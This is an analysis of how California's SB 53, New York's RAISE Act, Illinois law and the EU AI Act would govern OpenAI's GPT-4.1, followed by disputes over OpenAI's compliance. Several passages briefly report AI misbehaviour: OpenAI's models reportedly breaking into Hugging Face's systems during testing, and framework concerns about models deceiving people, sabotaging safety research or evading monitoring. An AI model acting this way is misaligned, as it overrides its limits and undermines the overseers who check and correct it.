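Under SB 53 a company must publish a "transparency report" on its website when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, or earlier. Deploying means making the model available to others for use, so a release only in the API counts. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out what a large developer has to include:

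- the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the company's website and a way to contact it;
- summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its own framework.

A system card containing this information is enough. The company may remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

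"Catastrophic risk" here covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a compliant report, makes misleading statements, or breaks its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A company that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues had found that some companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification, a problem this requirement addresses.

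The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It leaves that judgement to each large developer, who must explain in its framework how it decides. OpenAI's framework contains no clear test. It mentions that releasing an updated model may prompt a "lighter-touch" evaluation, so readers can't predict which of OpenAI's frequent ChatGPT updates will come with a report.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. It must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. They usually can't now, because a transparency report doesn't have to state the training computation, and a company with a model below the threshold doesn't have to publish anything.

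In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, but the proposal would not change which released models need a public report.

SB 53 could still lose force, because it doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). But an executive order doesn't repeal a state law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie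 Endowment, described California as beginning implementation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, revenue test and list of contents for the transparency report as SB 53. A system card can also serve as the report. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

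The amendments also removed a rule that might have mattered for GPT-4.1. According to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the original definition of a frontier model had two parts, the second of which dealt with models distilled from a larger frontier model. The current definition does not mention distillation.

New York goes further than California in other respects. Large developers must give a new state office a statement that discloses their owners and names people to contact. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These reports are exempt from public records requests.

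Illinois passed a similar law on 6 July 2026, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An auditor could in principle check facts that readers of a system card have to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for audits on the grounds that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential, so publishing more can't by itself justify trust.

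### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The company can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. According to the Act's preamble, computation used to produce synthetic training data also counts, which can matter for a small model trained on a larger one's output.

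These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, including GPT-4.1, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. The code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. For each one, the company gives the Commission's AI Office a detailed Model Report. The company has to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It doesn't have to publish one for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

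OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the company responsible for following the code. OpenAI promises to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't update a report if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

The EU code also brought back a risk that OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new framework includes "harmful manipulation", such as influence operations and election interference, which overlaps with the old persuasion category. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prefers to monitor for it after release.

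### GPT-4.1 as a new release

If OpenAI released GPT-4.1 today, its legal duties would depend on how much computation it used and how it built the model. The figures below are invented.

| Invented training history | California, and New York from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Report required | Presumed systemic risk |
| An older model trained with 9 × 10²⁵, then 2 × 10²⁵ of further training | Report required, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Presumed systemic risk |
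| One run of 5 × 10²⁵ | No report | Presumed systemic risk |
| A small model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ on text that a larger model used 4 × 10²⁴ to produce | Probably no report | Presumed systemic risk, because the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

The second row shows why a developer can't avoid the American laws by splitting training into stages. If OpenAI had made GPT-4.1 by training GPT-4o further, it would have to count the computation used to train both. The last row is less certain because neither state's law mentions distillation. The natural reading is that the computation for a new, smaller model is counted separately, even if the model learned from a very large one. By contrast, if OpenAI compressed an existing frontier model, it would arguably be modifying that model, and the original training would still count. GPT-4.1 mini and nano could therefore be above or below the threshold, depending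 on how OpenAI made them.

GPT-4.1 cost much less to use than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time. The lower price suggests that GPT-4.1 was smaller and probably took less computation to train, but this is weak evidence because a developer can train a small model for a very long time. If training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI could release GPT-4.1 in California today without a safety report, as it did in April 2025.

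If training GPT-4.1 took more than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 would require a report by the day of the API launch. The report might have been due two weeks earlier, when developers were using the model on OpenRouter under a codename. That would depend on the trial's main purpose, because SB 53 exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. The ChatGPT release in May would require another report only if OpenAI had substantially modified the model in between.

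The report could be short. OpenAI's launch post already described the model's uses and abilities, so the report would mainly add a summary of severe-risk tests. Given o3's results, that summary would probably have been reassuring.

EU law would cover GPT-4.1 at a much lower level of computation, but the public might still see no safety report. OpenAI has since assessed far more capable models and could argue that GPT-4.1 is similarly safe or safer. Heidecke made a similar comparison with o3 in 2025, but the code sets conditions for such comparisons, and regulators can examine the argument. GPT-4.1's weak resistance to jailbreaks would weaken that argument, since the comparison has to consider safeguards as well as abilities. Either way, OpenAI would have to publish a summary of the training data, which EU law requires for general-purpose models both above and below the 10²⁵ threshold.

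Performance is another possible test. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those whose performance is at most a year behind the best available. GPT-4.1 would have met that definition in April 2025, since it beat GPT-4o, which had been among the best models when it came out eleven months before, but it would not meet the definition today. A performance test keeps up with advances in the field, but developers and regulators can argue about which benchmarks to use. A threshold based on training computation is simpler for the developer to apply. It also does not count computation spent on answering, so offering a model as a Pro variant would not add to its total.

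### Compared with a system card and the 2025 hub

| | SB 53 report | Typical OpenAI system card | Safety Evaluations Hub, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it is due | By the day of deployment | Usually the day of release | No fixed date |
| Severe risks | Summary of assessments and results | Ratings, often with detailed tests | Nothing |
| Outside evaluators | Extent of their involvement | Often named, with findings | Nothing |
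| Refusals, jailbreaks and factual errors | Not required | Usually included | Scores for many models |
| Training data | Not required | A general paragraph | Nothing |

The hub could not have served as GPT-4.1's report under SB 53 because it contained no assessment of catastrophic risk. But a report could satisfy the law and still leave out everything in the hub. GPT-4.1's known weaknesses were mostly in everyday behaviour, so an assessment of catastrophic risk would have mattered less than more information about that behaviour, though it could matter most for a more dangerous model.

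### Complaints about OpenAI's compliance

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this reading but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had clarified in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods.

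The second dispute, in September, was about what OpenAI had published rather than whether it had followed its rules. OpenAI says in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it uses "risk tiers" from one to three to estimate how dangerous a model's abilities are. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and no assessment of the risk that humans lose control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, but a company then has to follow them.

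OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements.

The complaint is weakest on biology and cybersecurity. The second tier for biological and chemical threats is almost identical to the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and the cyber tiers correspond closely to High and Critical, so a reader of the system cards can work out roughly which tier applies. OpenAI has not defined any tiers for manipulation, so it had none to publish. The framework also commits OpenAI to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable".

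The complaint is much stronger on loss of control. OpenAI's tiers for this risk depend partly on whether a model can deceive people and evade monitoring, and the company says it currently estimates the risk's severity and probability. The Preparedness Framework's rating for AI self-improvement covers only part of that assessment. If OpenAI did the full assessment, SB 53 required it to publish a summary, and if it didn't, it may have broken its own framework. OpenAI's best defence is that the cards' tests of deception and monitoring amount to such a summary, even though they don't assign a tier.

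California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case against OpenAI under SB 53. A coalition of state attorneys general has written to the company demanding answers about its security breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In the letter, they raise possible violations of state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes.
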